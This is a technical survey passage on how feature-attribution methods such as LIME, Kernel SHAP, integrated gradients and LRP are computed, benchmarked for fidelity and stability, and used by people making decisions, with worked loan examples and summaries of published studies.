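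With language models, the amount of computation also depends on the number of outputs being explained. One forward pass gives the probability of every token in an answer, so LIME and Kernel SHAP can explain all of them with the same runs. A backward pass starts from a single number, so explaining each token of a 200-token answer separately takes 10,000 backward passes for IG with 50 steps and about 200 for LRP. Explaining one summary number, such as the log probability of the whole answer, takes only 50 for IG and one for LRP. Backward passes also require keeping the activations of many layers in memory, so a machine that can run a large model may not be able to compute its gradients.

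Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations*, use different methods to explain the two parts of a question-answering system. A retriever finds relevant documents, and a language model writes an answer from them. The retrievers are fairly small, with up to 568 million parameters, so the researchers apply IG with 100 steps, which scores every token without extra passes. For the language models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, they use a form of Kernel SHAP that treats each retrieved document as one feature.

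They first generate an answer using all the documents. They then remove some documents, supply the same answer, and record the probability the model assigns to each of its tokens. Exact Shapley values for 10 documents would require 1,024 coalitions, but the researchers use 100. To reduce the sampling error, they fit Kernel SHAP 200 times to different subsets of those runs and average the scores, which requires no further calls to the language model. In tests with five documents, where they could calculate the exact values, averaging brought the estimates closer to those values. Ordinary Kernel SHAP with complementary pairs was the most repeatable.

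Generating an answer and attributing it to 10 documents took an average of 27.1 seconds with Kernel SHAP, 27.7 with the averaged version and 28.7 with LIME, over 10 questions. Individual questions took between 18 and 45 seconds. The averages are close partly because they all include the time spent generating the answer. Randl and colleagues warn that the methods may need too much computation to monitor large systems in real time.

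Their procedure requires the probabilities of an answer that the user supplies. Some commercial interfaces return probabilities only for text the model has written, and others return only text. With either kind, IG and LRP are impossible, and LIME and SHAP work only if the user turns the text into a number.

One way is to ask a yes-or-no question many times and count the yeses, provided the model's answers vary at random. With 20 repeats, the estimated probability of a yes has a standard error of up to 0.11. Doing this for 100 coalitions takes 2,000 calls, and many real effects would still be too small to detect. Another way is to measure how similar each new answer is to the original. This needs fewer calls, but the scores reflect the similarity measure as well as the model, and a harmless change in wording may look like the effect of a missing document.

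Asking the model which documents it used takes only one more call. Randl and colleagues caution that a language model's attributions for its own answer may not reflect how it produced that answer. A user could instead explain an open model that gives similar answers, but those scores would describe the open model.

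## What fidelity tests measure and which methods they favour

Fidelity tests assess how accurately an explanation describes the model. For most trained networks nobody knows the correct attribution, so researchers test fidelity indirectly. They use the attribution scores to predict something they can measure, such as how the output changes when they remove the top-ranked features. For every test of this kind, they have to define what removing a feature means, and their definition can favour one method over another.

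### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion test replaces features with baseline values one at a time, starting with the one the explanation ranks highest, and records the output after each step. The rationale in *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* is that removing the cause of a decision should change that decision. An insertion test starts from the baseline and restores the features in the same order. Researchers usually summarise the resulting curve in either test by the area under it, which is its average height.

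The refused loan applicant's score has two exact explanations, one for each baseline. With the average applicant as the baseline, missed payments count most, then income and debt. With a baseline of zeros, debt counts most, then missed payments, and income counts in the applicant's favour. Because both explain a low score, removing features in a good order should raise the score quickly, so a higher curve is better.

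| Replacement values | Order of removal | Score after 0, 1, 2 and 3 removals | Average height |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average applicant | Missed payments, income, debt | 27, 39, 49, 58 | 43.5 |
| Average applicant | Debt, missed payments, income | 27, 36, 48, 58 | 42.2 |
| Zeros | Missed payments, income, debt | 27, 43, 23, 50 | 34.8 |
| Zeros | Debt, missed payments, income | 27, 54, 70, 50 | 54.2 |

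Each explanation scores highest when the test uses the same baseline as the explanation. A test that blacks out pixels favours IG with a black baseline, and one that fills patches with their average colour favours LIME's default settings.

A good deletion score shows that the features the explanation ranks highest do change the output when they are replaced. The sizes of the attributions may still be wrong, because only their order affects the curve. The test can also give the same result for explanations that disagree. For the lender who offers the smaller of two amounts, replacing either income or collateral with zero cuts the offer from 1 to 0, so SHAP, IG and LIME all get the same curve.

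The output may also fall because the altered input is unlike the training data, not because it has lost evidence. For example, if part of a photograph is replaced with a grey patch, the network may respond to the edge of the patch.

If insertion and deletion use the same replacement values, inserting features from most to least important gives the same curve as deleting them from least to most important, read backwards. Reporting both insertion and deletion curves therefore checks the bottom of the ranking as well as the top, but it does not correct for badly chosen replacement values.

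### Infidelity

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed a measure that also uses the sizes of the scores:

$$\mathrm{INFD}=\mathbb{E}_I\Bigl[\bigl(I^\top\phi-(f(x)-f(x-I))\bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

Here $I$ is a random change subtracted from the input, and $\phi_i$ is the change in output that the explanation predicts per unit of feature $i$. A SHAP or IG score covers the feature's whole distance from the baseline, so for these methods $\phi_i$ is the score divided by that distance. A value of zero means the explanation predicted every change correctly. The measure resembles surrogate fit, except that the surrogate must match the model at the input.

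Infidelity can depend heavily on the choice of $I$. Take the lender who offers the smaller of two amounts, and suppose income supports an amount of 1, collateral supports 3, and the baseline is zero. The table gives the infidelity of three explanations, with LIME's sample weights concentrated on the input. The changes listed in each row are equally likely.

| Changes in the test | SHAP (0.5, 0.5) | IG (1, 0) | LIME (1, 1) |
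|---|---|---|---|
| Remove income or collateral | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Remove income, collateral or both | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Shrink income or collateral by 10% | 0.0025 | 0 | 0.005 |

Each of the three methods does best in one row. LIME with a narrow weighting measures the effect of removing one feature at a time, so it scores perfectly when the test only removes single features. IG does best in the last row because its attributions equal slope times value for this applicant. In the middle row, made-up attributions of (0.67, 0.67) would beat all three methods, with an infidelity of 0.11.

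Kernel SHAP's regression minimises the same kind of squared error, with coalitions weighted by the Shapley kernel. A benchmark that drew its removals from that kernel would therefore favour SHAP by construction. Low infidelity is good evidence that an explanation predicts how the model's output changes under the perturbations tested, but only weak evidence that it does so for other perturbations.

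### Removing features and retraining

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2019) introduced ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", to avoid testing a model on inputs unlike those it was trained on. The researcher removes the top-ranked features from every training and test example, trains a new model on the altered training examples, and measures how far accuracy falls on the altered test examples. On image networks, Hooker and colleagues found that the plain gradient and IG did no better than removing pixels at random.

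A large fall in accuracy after retraining shows that the removed features held information that the remaining ones can't replace. This is a property of the data, and the original model may have worked differently. Suppose a loan form asks for monthly and annual income, and the lender's network uses only the monthly figure. A perfect explanation ranks monthly income first. Retrained without monthly income, the network uses annual income instead and loses no accuracy, so the perfect explanation fails the test.

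Retraining can also let the network use the shape of the removed region as a clue to the class. If the pixels removed from pictures of cats always form a cat shape, the new network can learn to identify cats from that shape.

The test takes a lot of computation, since each method needs a new model trained for every share of features removed. For tabular data, *AGOP-IxG* uses ROAR with a single global ranking of the columns, and bases LIME's ranking on 500 training examples because LIME has to fit a surrogate for each one. A method could do well on this version of the test and still be wrong about individual applicants.

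### Planted shortcuts

A researcher can get closer to a known answer by planting a feature in the training data and checking whether the explanation finds it. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, did this with 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs. In one version, 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures had a translucent watermark over part of the image, so the watermark helped to identify dogs. In a second version, half of each class had the watermark, and in a third no picture had it.

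They trained image networks on each version and tested each network on all three. The figures give the probability, in per cent, that a network rates a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture.

| Training data | Tested with watermark mostly on dogs | Tested with watermark on half of each class | Tested with no watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark mostly on dogs | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
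| Watermark on half of each class | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| No watermark | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

The first network clearly relied on the watermark. If attributions reflect what a model has learned, the watermark should score much higher for this network than for the others. Clark and colleagues tested IG, GradientSHAP (another name for expected gradients), two LRP rules and deconvolution, an older method. All five highlighted the watermark whenever it was in the picture, whichever network they were explaining. Its presence explained more than 45% of the variation in the importance assigned to the region, while the training data explained at most 3%. The heatmaps resembled the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all.

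This casts doubt on a well-known success of LRP, which highlighted a photographer's watermark in pictures of horses. The network may have used the watermark, but LRP might have highlighted it even if the network hadn't.

Part of the result does not count against the explanation methods. The performance of the network that had never seen a watermark fell from 89.8 to 84.7 when watermarks appeared mostly on dogs, so the watermarks affected its output and a faithful explanation should assign them some relevance. Clark and colleagues also took absolute values, which discards whether the watermark counted for or against "dog". The more damaging finding is that networks relying on the watermark to very different degrees got such similar scores.

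Multiplying by pixel values probably contributes to the problem. With IG and a black baseline, for example, bright marks tend to score highly. When Clark and colleagues encoded bright areas as small numbers instead of large ones, the five methods gave watermarks much less importance.

A planted shortcut can also make an explanation method look better than it is, because a method that finds one obvious mark may still miss subtle or spread-out patterns. The test works only if the researcher has confirmed that the network uses the mark.

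### Randomising the model's weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a test that doesn't require knowing the correct explanation. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the heatmaps before and after. An explanation that hardly changes can't depend much on what the network learned. The plain gradient's heatmaps changed, while those from guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals during the backward pass, stayed almost the same. IG's heatmaps still showed the outline of the picture, because the method multiplies gradients by the input.

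Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, gave a mathematical reason why several methods fail, including some LRP rules. Under the positive-only rule, every unit passes on its relevance in positive shares. Suppose each layer has two units, and each unit sends 60% of its relevance to the unit directly below it and 40% to the other:

| Layers passed | Relevance starts in unit 1 | Relevance starts in unit 2 |
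|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.600, 0.400) | (0.400, 0.600) |
| 2 | (0.520, 0.480) | (0.480, 0.520) |
| 3 | (0.504, 0.496) | (0.496, 0.504) |

After three layers, the scores barely depend on where the relevance started. If the two units stand for "cat" and "dog", the heatmaps for the two classes are nearly identical, and randomising the layers above would hardly change them. If the shares are 1.5 and −0.5 instead, the scores after three layers are (4.5, −3.5) and (−3.5, 4.5). The starting point stays visible, but the scores grow. The positive-only rule prevents this growth, which is one reason practitioners like it, but information from the upper layers fades.

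Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) replied in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showing that random noise unrelated to the network can get an excellent score because the noise before randomisation doesn't resemble the noise after it. They also pointed out that randomising from the top leaves activations in the lower layers unchanged. Channels with large activations will probably still contribute strongly to the output, so even a faithful explanation should keep some of its structure. The methods that did best on randomisation were not the ones that did best when the researchers removed features and measured the change in output.

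The reply is a valid objection to using the test to rank methods, but it does not refute Sixt and colleagues' argument. That argument is about the effect of applying the positive-only rule over many layers, and it holds whether or not the test is sound. How much information is lost depends on how many layers use the rule and how widely they mix their inputs. The argument does not apply to the epsilon rule with a very small ε in ReLU networks, where the rule amounts to gradient times input. Sarpong and Commey give LRP a single "pass" in their summary table, which is too simple because the result depends on which rules are used.

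### Benchmarks from 2024 and earlier

The largest comparison of the older methods is LATEC, which Klein, Lüth and colleagues, in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, published in 2024. It covers up to 17 explanation methods, 20 metrics and three kinds of data: photographs and other flat images, three-dimensional scans, and point clouds, which describe objects as sets of points in space. For each kind of data, the researchers used three datasets and three network designs, two convolutional and one transformer. The table gives each method's average rank over 11 fidelity metrics, where 1 is best:

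| Data | Methods ranked | LIME | Kernel SHAP | IG | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 17 | 14.7 | 14.3 | 7.5 | 12.5 |
| 3D scans | 17 | 8.8 | 8.8 | 8.6 | 13.0 |
| Point clouds | 14 | 5.2 | 7.0 | 7.5 | 9.4 |

LIME had the worst average on images and the best on point clouds. LIME and Kernel SHAP scored patches of an image instead of pixels, and Klein and colleagues note that both methods' performance on images and scans depends heavily on how the user draws the patches.

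The averages also hide how much a method's rank varies between metrics. On images, IG came first on deletion but 13th on sufficiency, which checks whether inputs with similar explanations get the same label. LRP came first on sufficiency but 16th on ROAD, a removal test that fills in missing pixels without retraining. Klein and colleagues tested whether each method's rank varied less across metrics than it would if the rankings were random. It did in seven of the nine combinations of image dataset and network for Kernel SHAP, five for LIME, three for IG and two for LRP.

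LRP's poor result partly reflects the rules used. For transformers, Klein and colleagues used a positive-only rule that they say biases the relevance, and they did not include AttnLRP. On pixel flipping, a form of deletion test, LATEC ranked the plain gradient ninth and LRP 14th. *Playing the network backward* (2026) tuned LRP's settings and got the opposite order on pixel flipping. The gamma rule scored 4.43, the plain gradient 5.91 and LIME 5.99, where lower is better. The tuning gives LRP an advantage, but it also shows that a single rank for LRP means little, because the results depend on the settings.

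The LATEC and ROAR results also conflict. Using ROAR, Hooker and colleagues found that VarGrad and a squared version of SmoothGrad, two ways of combining gradients from noisy copies of the input, beat random removal. Klein and colleagues, using LATEC, found no substantial gain in fidelity from VarGrad or SmoothGrad.

*A comparative study of additive local explanation methods based on feature influences* tested LIME and SHAP on 304 tabular datasets from the public repository OpenML. Both worked efficiently with many features and gave readable global explanations, but their local explanations lacked precision. Methods that evaluate selected groups of features gave better local explanations but took much longer when there were many features. Because it used so many datasets, the study provides stronger evidence than most studies of tabular data, though it covers only two of the four methods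 compared here.

On one of OpenXAI's public leaderboards, the plain gradient and gradient times input swap ranks depending on the test, even though the model is the same. For logistic regressions, OpenXAI treats the model's coefficients as the correct explanation. On one dataset, the plain gradient shares 92% of its top features with the coefficients, and gradient times input shares 57%. A second test alters the features that each method ranks highest and measures how far the predicted probability moves, with larger changes scoring better. The probability moves by 0.297 for the gradient and 0.395 for gradient times input. Coefficients measure sensitivity, so the first test favours methods that report slopes. Integrated gradients' rankings match the coefficients perfectly, which suggests that OpenXAI's version leaves out the usual multiplication by the distance from the baseline.

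### Newer tests on transformers

Image benchmarks often rely on convolutional networks, and Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, asked whether their rankings hold for transformers. They applied 13 methods to eight image networks and 1,000 photographs. These are the results for ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer and the only one of the eight to which AttnLRP applied:

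| Method | Faithfulness correlation | Faithfulness estimate | Highest score falls on the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradientSHAP | 0.018 | 0.025 | 70% |
| IG | 0.012 | 0.016 | 64% |
| AttnLRP | −0.009 | −0.025 | 83% |
| LIME | −0.014 | −0.051 | 87% |

The two fidelity measures correlate the scores of removed pixels with the change in output. The last column shows how often the highest-scoring pixel lies in a box around the object, which a random pixel does 61% of the time. LIME ranks last on both fidelity measures and first on location. The location measure is closer to a test of plausibility than of fidelity, because a network may rely on the background.

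The differences in fidelity are too small to support a ranking. Across all eight networks, faithfulness correlation stayed between −0.072 and 0.085, and the differences between methods were not statistically significant (p = 0.57). The set-up may partly explain this result. Each run altered only 224 of 50,176 pixels (less than 0.5%), and the researchers took absolute values before scoring. This makes a pixel that counts against a class look the same as one that counts for it, although removing them should move the output in opposite directions.

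The methods did differ on location, but their ranking changed from network to network. The rank correlation between two networks averaged 0.35, and was 0.17 between a standard convolutional network and a transformer with a simplified form of attention. Klein and colleagues had concluded that rankings usually carry over between architectures, with exceptions including LRP. The two studies measured different things, and Nishankar and colleagues chose more varied networks, so both conclusions may hold for their own tests.

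In their retrieval study, Randl and colleagues found almost no difference between LIME and SHAP for language models. They masked parts of the input, first from most to least relevant and then in the reverse order, and measured the gap between the two resulting curves. With five documents and 30 altered prompts, LIME and every version of Kernel SHAP scored 0.72, the same as exact Shapley values. ContextCite and MIRAGE, two methods built to attribute answers to documents, scored 0.38 and 0.25. However, these methods give each document one score for the whole answer, while the test checked each word separately.

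The methods tied partly because five documents have only 32 coalitions, so 30 prompts cover nearly all of them. The language models' outputs also tended to depend on only one or two documents, so any method that finds those documents gets most of the order right.

On the retrievers, which select the documents, IG came first or tied for first, but only with a carefully chosen baseline:

| Retriever | IG, "unknown word" baseline | IG, zeros | IG, padding | LIME | Kernel SHAP |
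|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRAGON | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Arctic Embed 2 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

IG falls behind the other two methods when its baseline is zeros or padding, the filler that marks empty space after a text. Randl and colleagues chose the baseline with the same measure they used to compare the methods, which gives IG an advantage. Readers would also need to know which token replaces masked words in the test, since IG would have a further advantage if its baseline were made of the same token.

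Which LRP variant scores best also depends on the test. You et al. note that AttnLRP beats CP-LRP on insertion and deletion, but in their own experiments CP-LRP agreed better with leave-one-out.

### Testing explanations of a model's internal features

Researchers can check an attribution directly inside a language model by switching a feature off or turning it up. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, used GPT-2 Small and a sparse autoencoder. This second network rewrites the model's internal activations as a long list of features, most of them inactive at any moment. They trained small classifiers to predict from these features whether a film review was positive, then explained the classifiers with SHAP, IG and gradient times input.

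One study checked the scores by turning up one feature at a time and measuring how far GPT-2's preference for the word "wonderful" over "awful" moved. For a small neural classifier with 116 features, the size of this effect correlated at 0.279 with SHAP's scores and 0.278 with those of integrated gradients. Neither method reliably predicted the effect's direction. The methods' scores correlated much more strongly with one another, at 0.42 to 0.80, so their agreement was poor evidence that they were right.

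The study also compared SHAP scores for a single review with SHAP scores averaged over many reviews. This time the researchers switched features off, and the table shows the average correlation with the size of the effect for the same classifier:

| Features included | Scores for this review | Averaged scores |
|---|---|---|
| All candidates | 0.345 | −0.223 |
| Only features active in this review | 0.077 | 0.371 |

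The single-review scores did far better in the first row largely because they reflected which features were active. Many features that matter on average are inactive in any one review, and switching off an inactive feature changes nothing. Among active features, the averaged scores predicted the size of the effect better. The single-review scores also lost their advantage with a linear classifier, though the remaining difference was not statistically significant. They still predicted the direction of an effect better, but the correlation was weak, at 0.094.

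Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew where the change in sentiment came from. SHAP ranked a changed feature above an unchanged one 79% of the time when they added a clause expressing sentiment, but 52% of the time, barely better than chance, when they deleted the only sentiment word.

These results underrate SHAP and IG, because the scores explained the classifier while the interventions measured GPT-2. A feature can matter to the classifier without affecting which word GPT-2 gives a higher probability, so even an explanation perfectly faithful to the classifier could get a low correlation. The activity control is useful in other studies too, since any test that includes many inactive features will give a method credit for identifying them as inactive.

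### What would settle a ranking

The ranking of the four methods depends on the test, data and model. IG did better than LIME on LATEC's images and in the intrusion-detection study, but worse on point clouds and, with a different baseline, on the retrievers. LRP's rank depends on which rules it uses. LIME and Kernel SHAP often perform similarly when they assign scores to the same few large units, though their results differed clearly in the intrusion-detection study. A method can also rank high without being useful, because all the methods compared may be poor. For example, SHAP and IG were little better than guessing for predicting how a model would respond to changes.

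A more decisive test would measure the effect that the explanation is supposed to report, then check whether the scores vary with it across models. Clark and colleagues' experiment could do this with a small change. They ran every network on each picture with and without the watermark, so they could record how much the output changed and compare that with the importance given to the watermarked region. A faithful method should give the region a high score in networks where the watermark changes the output a lot and a low score where it does not. An edge detector would fail because it gives the region the same score for every network.

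The researchers would also need to choose each method's settings on separate data and keep the signs of the scores. Training the networks on pictures with missing regions would mean that removing a region no longer produced an input unlike the training data. The test would then show which method best tracks the effect of adding a visible mark to a picture. It would not show how to divide the loan applicant's 31-point gap, because the right division depends on the comparison the lender and the applicant have agreed to use.

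## Stability, and whether people can rely on the explanations

An explanation can change when someone reruns the method, the input changes slightly, or the developer retrains the model. Faults in the method cause only some of these changes.

### Running the method again

IG, LRP and TreeSHAP give the same scores every time they explain the same input, as long as the settings and the baseline stay fixed. Kernel SHAP does too if it uses every coalition. LIME and sampled Kernel SHAP vary between runs because they draw random samples.

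A user can make LIME repeatable by fixing the random seed, the number from which software generates its random draws. This hides the variation without making the scores more accurate, because the seed only selects one of many possible sets of samples. Repeatability also doesn't show that an explanation reflects the model, since an edge detector gives the same output for an image every time without using the model.

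### Changing the input slightly

Yeh and colleagues, who also proposed infidelity, define max-sensitivity as the largest change in the scores that a small change in the input can cause:

$$\mathrm{SENS}_{\max}(\phi,f,x,r)=\max_{\|y-x\|\le r}\ \|\phi(f,y)-\phi(f,x)\| .$$

Here $\phi(f,x)$ is the list of scores for input $x$, and $r$ is the largest change allowed. Researchers estimate the maximum by trying random inputs within distance $r$ of $x$, so they may miss the worst case.

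Max-sensitivity depends on the units of the inputs and on what the method measures. For the linear loan formula, SHAP's max-sensitivity at $r=1$ is 8, because one more missed payment changes the SHAP score for missed payments by 8 points. If the lender records debt as a fraction instead of a percentage, this rises to 60, although the model is the same. The plain gradient has a max-sensitivity of 0, because the formula's slopes never change. Both methods describe the formula correctly, so the difference is no reason to prefer the gradient.

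Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond single-model XAI*, used a rank correlation instead, which avoids the problem of comparing scores of different sizes. They moved each record's numbers about 5% of the way towards a typical record from a neighbouring cluster, and gave each categorical feature a 5% chance of changing. They discarded altered records that changed the predicted class, then averaged the correlation between the original explanation and the new ones. These are the results for one neural network per dataset, where 1 means that the ranking never changed:

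| Dataset | LIME | SHAP | DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census income) | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.85 |
| Bank | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.79 |
| HELOC (home-equity credit) | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.84 |
| Cancer | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0.98 |
| White wine | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.93 |

The gap is too large to ignore, but the comparison mixes two kinds of instability. LIME and sampled SHAP would have scored below 1 even on identical records, and the paper does not separate that variation from the effect of changing the input. SHAP's scores look surprisingly low given that its exact values should change little when the input to a smooth network changes little, so I suspect sampling noise or the settings. Vascotto and colleagues had also picked DeepLIFT because it was the most consistent method in their preliminary tests.

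The stability ranking of the methods does not always hold either. On handwritten digits, Yeh and colleagues measured a max-sensitivity of 0.35 for SHAP and 0.47 for integrated gradients, where lower is more stable.

### An audit that rewards empty explanations

Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, combine stability and fidelity in a single "Trust Score". They tested it on 253 records about malnutrition in Madagascar, each with 83 features. For 30 test records, they added random noise ten times and measured how far the distribution of importance shifted. The stability scores, where 1 means no change, were:

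| Model | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 0.98 | 0.66 |
| Neural network | 0.69 | 0.74 |

SHAP did better on the trees, where TreeSHAP involves no sampling. But part of its 0.98 comes from cases where XGBoost's confidence in some predictions was so high that TreeSHAP gave every feature a score of zero. The researchers added a tiny constant to each score to make the calculation possible, so two all-zero explanations count as a perfect match. Yeh and colleagues had pointed out the general problem in 2019, when they showed that an explanation that never changes, whatever the input, has the best possible max-sensitivity.

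The fidelity half of the Trust Score has a more serious fault. The formula is

$$F_k(x)=1-\frac{|f(x)-f(x_{\setminus F_k})|}{|f(x)|+\epsilon},$$

where $x_{\setminus F_k}$ is the input with its $k$ highest-ranked features replaced by averages. The paper treats a value near 1 as a sign that removing those features shifts the prediction noticeably. The formula does the opposite. If removing them cuts the output from 0.9 to 0.1, the score is 0.11, and if removing them changes nothing, the score is 1.

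Removing LIME's top three features changed the neural network's output by only 1.6% on average, while removing SHAP's top three changed it by 16%. The paper nevertheless gives LIME the higher Trust Score, 0.81 compared with 0.73 for SHAP. Recalculating the scores with the size of the change as the fidelity score reverses the order, giving 0.43 for LIME and 0.47 for SHAP. The paper's stability figures are still usable, but its combined scores are not.

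### When the explanation ought to change

Return to the lender who offers the smaller of two amounts, with a baseline of zeros. An applicant's income supports 1.00 and their collateral supports 1.01, so income limits the offer. If the collateral's value falls slightly, to 0.99, collateral becomes the limit:

| Collateral | Offer | IG (income, collateral) | SHAP (income, collateral) |
|---|---|---|---|
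| 1.01 | 1.00 | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | (0, 0.99) | (0.495, 0.495) |

The limiting factor changes between the two cases, and an applicant who wants a larger loan needs to know that. IG looks extremely unstable here because its attributions reflect this change. SHAP's attributions hardly change, since SHAP doesn't distinguish the two cases.

The case is simpler when a model's output jumps. If a lender's model deducts 30 points for a third missed payment, an explanation that stayed the same on both sides of that threshold would be wrong.

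Instability is more worrying when the explanation changes much more than the model does. Yeh and colleagues prove that an explanation much more sensitive than the model must have high infidelity somewhere nearby. They also show that averaging explanations over nearby inputs can reduce both sensitivity and infidelity. On the digits, averaging lowered IG's max-sensitivity from 0.47 to 0.26 and its infidelity from 1.88 to 1.72. Sarpong and Commey conclude that stability and fidelity are not strictly opposed, and that the tension is between fidelity at one input and fidelity averaged over its neighbourhood. For the applicant above, averaging would give income and collateral about half the credit each. That fairly summarises similar applicants, but it does not identify what limits this applicant's offer.

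### Retraining the model

Two models can be equally accurate and still use different features. If a form asks for both monthly and annual income, one training run may produce a model that uses the monthly figure and another a model that uses the annual figure. Faithful explanations of the two models should then differ. Implementation invariance does not apply, because the two networks would give different outputs if the monthly and annual figures conflicted.

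Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, trained a linear regression and a random forest on the same diabetes data. The models performed about equally well and agreed on 94% of predictions, but SHAP could give quite different explanations even for predictions they shared. In another test, on breast cancer data, the SHAP explanations of a classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to distinguish from those of the same classifier trained on random labels. The second result seems worse to me because the explanations don't warn the reader that a model is useless, whereas the differing explanations in the first test may both be correct, since the models are different. Both comparisons use individual examples, so they don't show how common either problem is.

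Vascotto and colleagues suggest averaging explanations from several models. They expected explanations to be more stable for records on which a nearest-neighbour model, a random forest and a neural network all made the same prediction. For the neural network, this was true on three datasets and false on two. On the wine data, records on which the models agreed had the more stable explanation in only 5% of comparisons with records on which they disagreed. A stable explanation is therefore weak evidence that other models would support the prediction. Averaging also produces an explanation of all three models together, although only one of them refused the applicant.

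### Whether attributions improve decisions

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur and colleagues (2020) observed 11 data scientists and surveyed 197 to see how they used SHAP and a tool for displaying interpretable models. Many trusted the tools too much, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed.

Yeh and colleagues ran a small test in which the right answer was known. They trained two classifiers on captioned pictures of birds and frogs, one that relied on the picture and one that relied on the caption. Sixteen people saw explanations and had to work out which input the model was using. They were right 53% of the time with IG, barely better than chance, and 88% of the time with an explanation based on the effect of removing the picture or the caption. The second explanation had an advantage because it tested exactly the question people had to answer, but that is also a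 good argument for choosing explanations to fit the question.

Better understanding need not lead to better decisions. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 people, including professional fraud analysts. Each person saw cases with no explanation and with eight versions of SHAP that differed in how they treated missing features. The researchers reported odds ratios, which here compare the odds of an outcome with and without an explanation:

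| Version of SHAP | Correct decision | Higher confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Average baseline | 1.05 | 1.49 |
| Marginal | 0.76 | 1.11 |
| Conditional | 0.99 | 1.58 |
| Counterfactual | 1.02 | 1.55 |

None of the eight versions of SHAP reliably improved accuracy, but several made people more confident. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out modest effects on accuracy. The version with a baseline of zeros did best on a deletion test, yet participants rated it the most confusing. The study suggests that choosing a version by its deletion score will not find the one that helps analysts most.

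Medical trials often compare doctors working alone with doctors who get both a prediction and an explanation. Any improvement may then come from the prediction. Trials that test the two separately are more informative:

| Task | Measure | Alone | With prediction | With prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scans, 35 neurosurgeons | Accuracy | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| Insulin doses, 8 clinicians | Average error, units | 1.14 | 1.01 | 0.89 |
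| Lung cancer outcomes, 20 physicians | Accuracy | 57% | – | 65% |

The neurosurgeons' explanations were SmoothGrad heatmaps. The extra 0.8 points were not statistically significant, and 31% of the decisions that people changed after seeing a heatmap were wrong. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports these results in a systematic review of 51 studies, only eight of which it rated at low risk of bias. Explanations increased trust in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it directly. In one of the better studies, 45 emergency physicians used heatmaps during routine work and did not change their diagnoses. A trial with 118 participants without medical expertise found that counterfactual images led to better understanding, higher trust and greater satisfaction than LIME and LRP heatmaps.

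The insulin study, *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026), used a variant of Shapley values that also scores pairs of features. Showing the explanations gave no significant improvement over showing the predicted dose alone, but clinicians' average confidence rose from 7.79 to 8.49 out of 10. The researchers then replaced the explanations with shuffled ones in ten cases without telling the clinicians. The benefit shrank and sometimes turned into harm, especially for junior doctors. So the clinicians paid attention to the explanations but could not always tell when they were wrong.

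He and colleagues had also adjusted their method to make its output agree with medical knowledge. This makes explanations more plausible, but if the model itself departs from medical knowledge, the adjustment could hide the fault a doctor needs to see.

The lung cancer trial in *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool* found a significant improvement when physicians used a model and SHAP together. They made each judgement first without help and then with both, so the trial can't show what SHAP added beyond the model.

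Other research supports this, with exceptions. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) cites a meta-analysis in which explanations based on features or rules often gave no benefit over the prediction alone. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) cites a 2021 study in which people given LIME or SHAP were less accurate than people given only the raw data. However, Baer and colleagues list several studies in which explanations reduced over-reliance and improved decisions. Attributions may sometimes help, but the evidence shows that higher confidence is not a sign that they have.

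### Explanations from an interested party

In these trials, the people who supplied the explanations wanted readers to make good decisions, but a lender explaining a refusal to an applicant may not share that aim. Bordt and colleagues call the first kind of setting cooperative and the second adversarial, and argue that post-hoc explanations are unsuitable for adversarial settings.

A model's owner can deliberately make its explanations misleading, but can also influence them without being dishonest. A lender, for example, chooses the model, the explanation method, its settings and the reference data. Each choice usually has several defensible options, and the lender can keep the combination that causes it the least trouble. In one of Bordt and colleagues' examples, comparing a person with their own group instead of the whole population moved almost all the attribution from one feature to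 another.

Counterfactual explanations, which state a change that would have reversed the decision, also leave room to choose among several explanations. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 of them per person for a typical model of the German Credit data.

Having an independent examiner check the lender's explanations would not solve the problem. To check them, she would need to run the model on inputs of her choice. Bordt and colleagues argue that an examiner with that access should ignore the explanations and test the lender's decisions directly, for example by comparing approval rates between groups. Even access to the code and training data would not tell her which of several reasonable explanations was correct.

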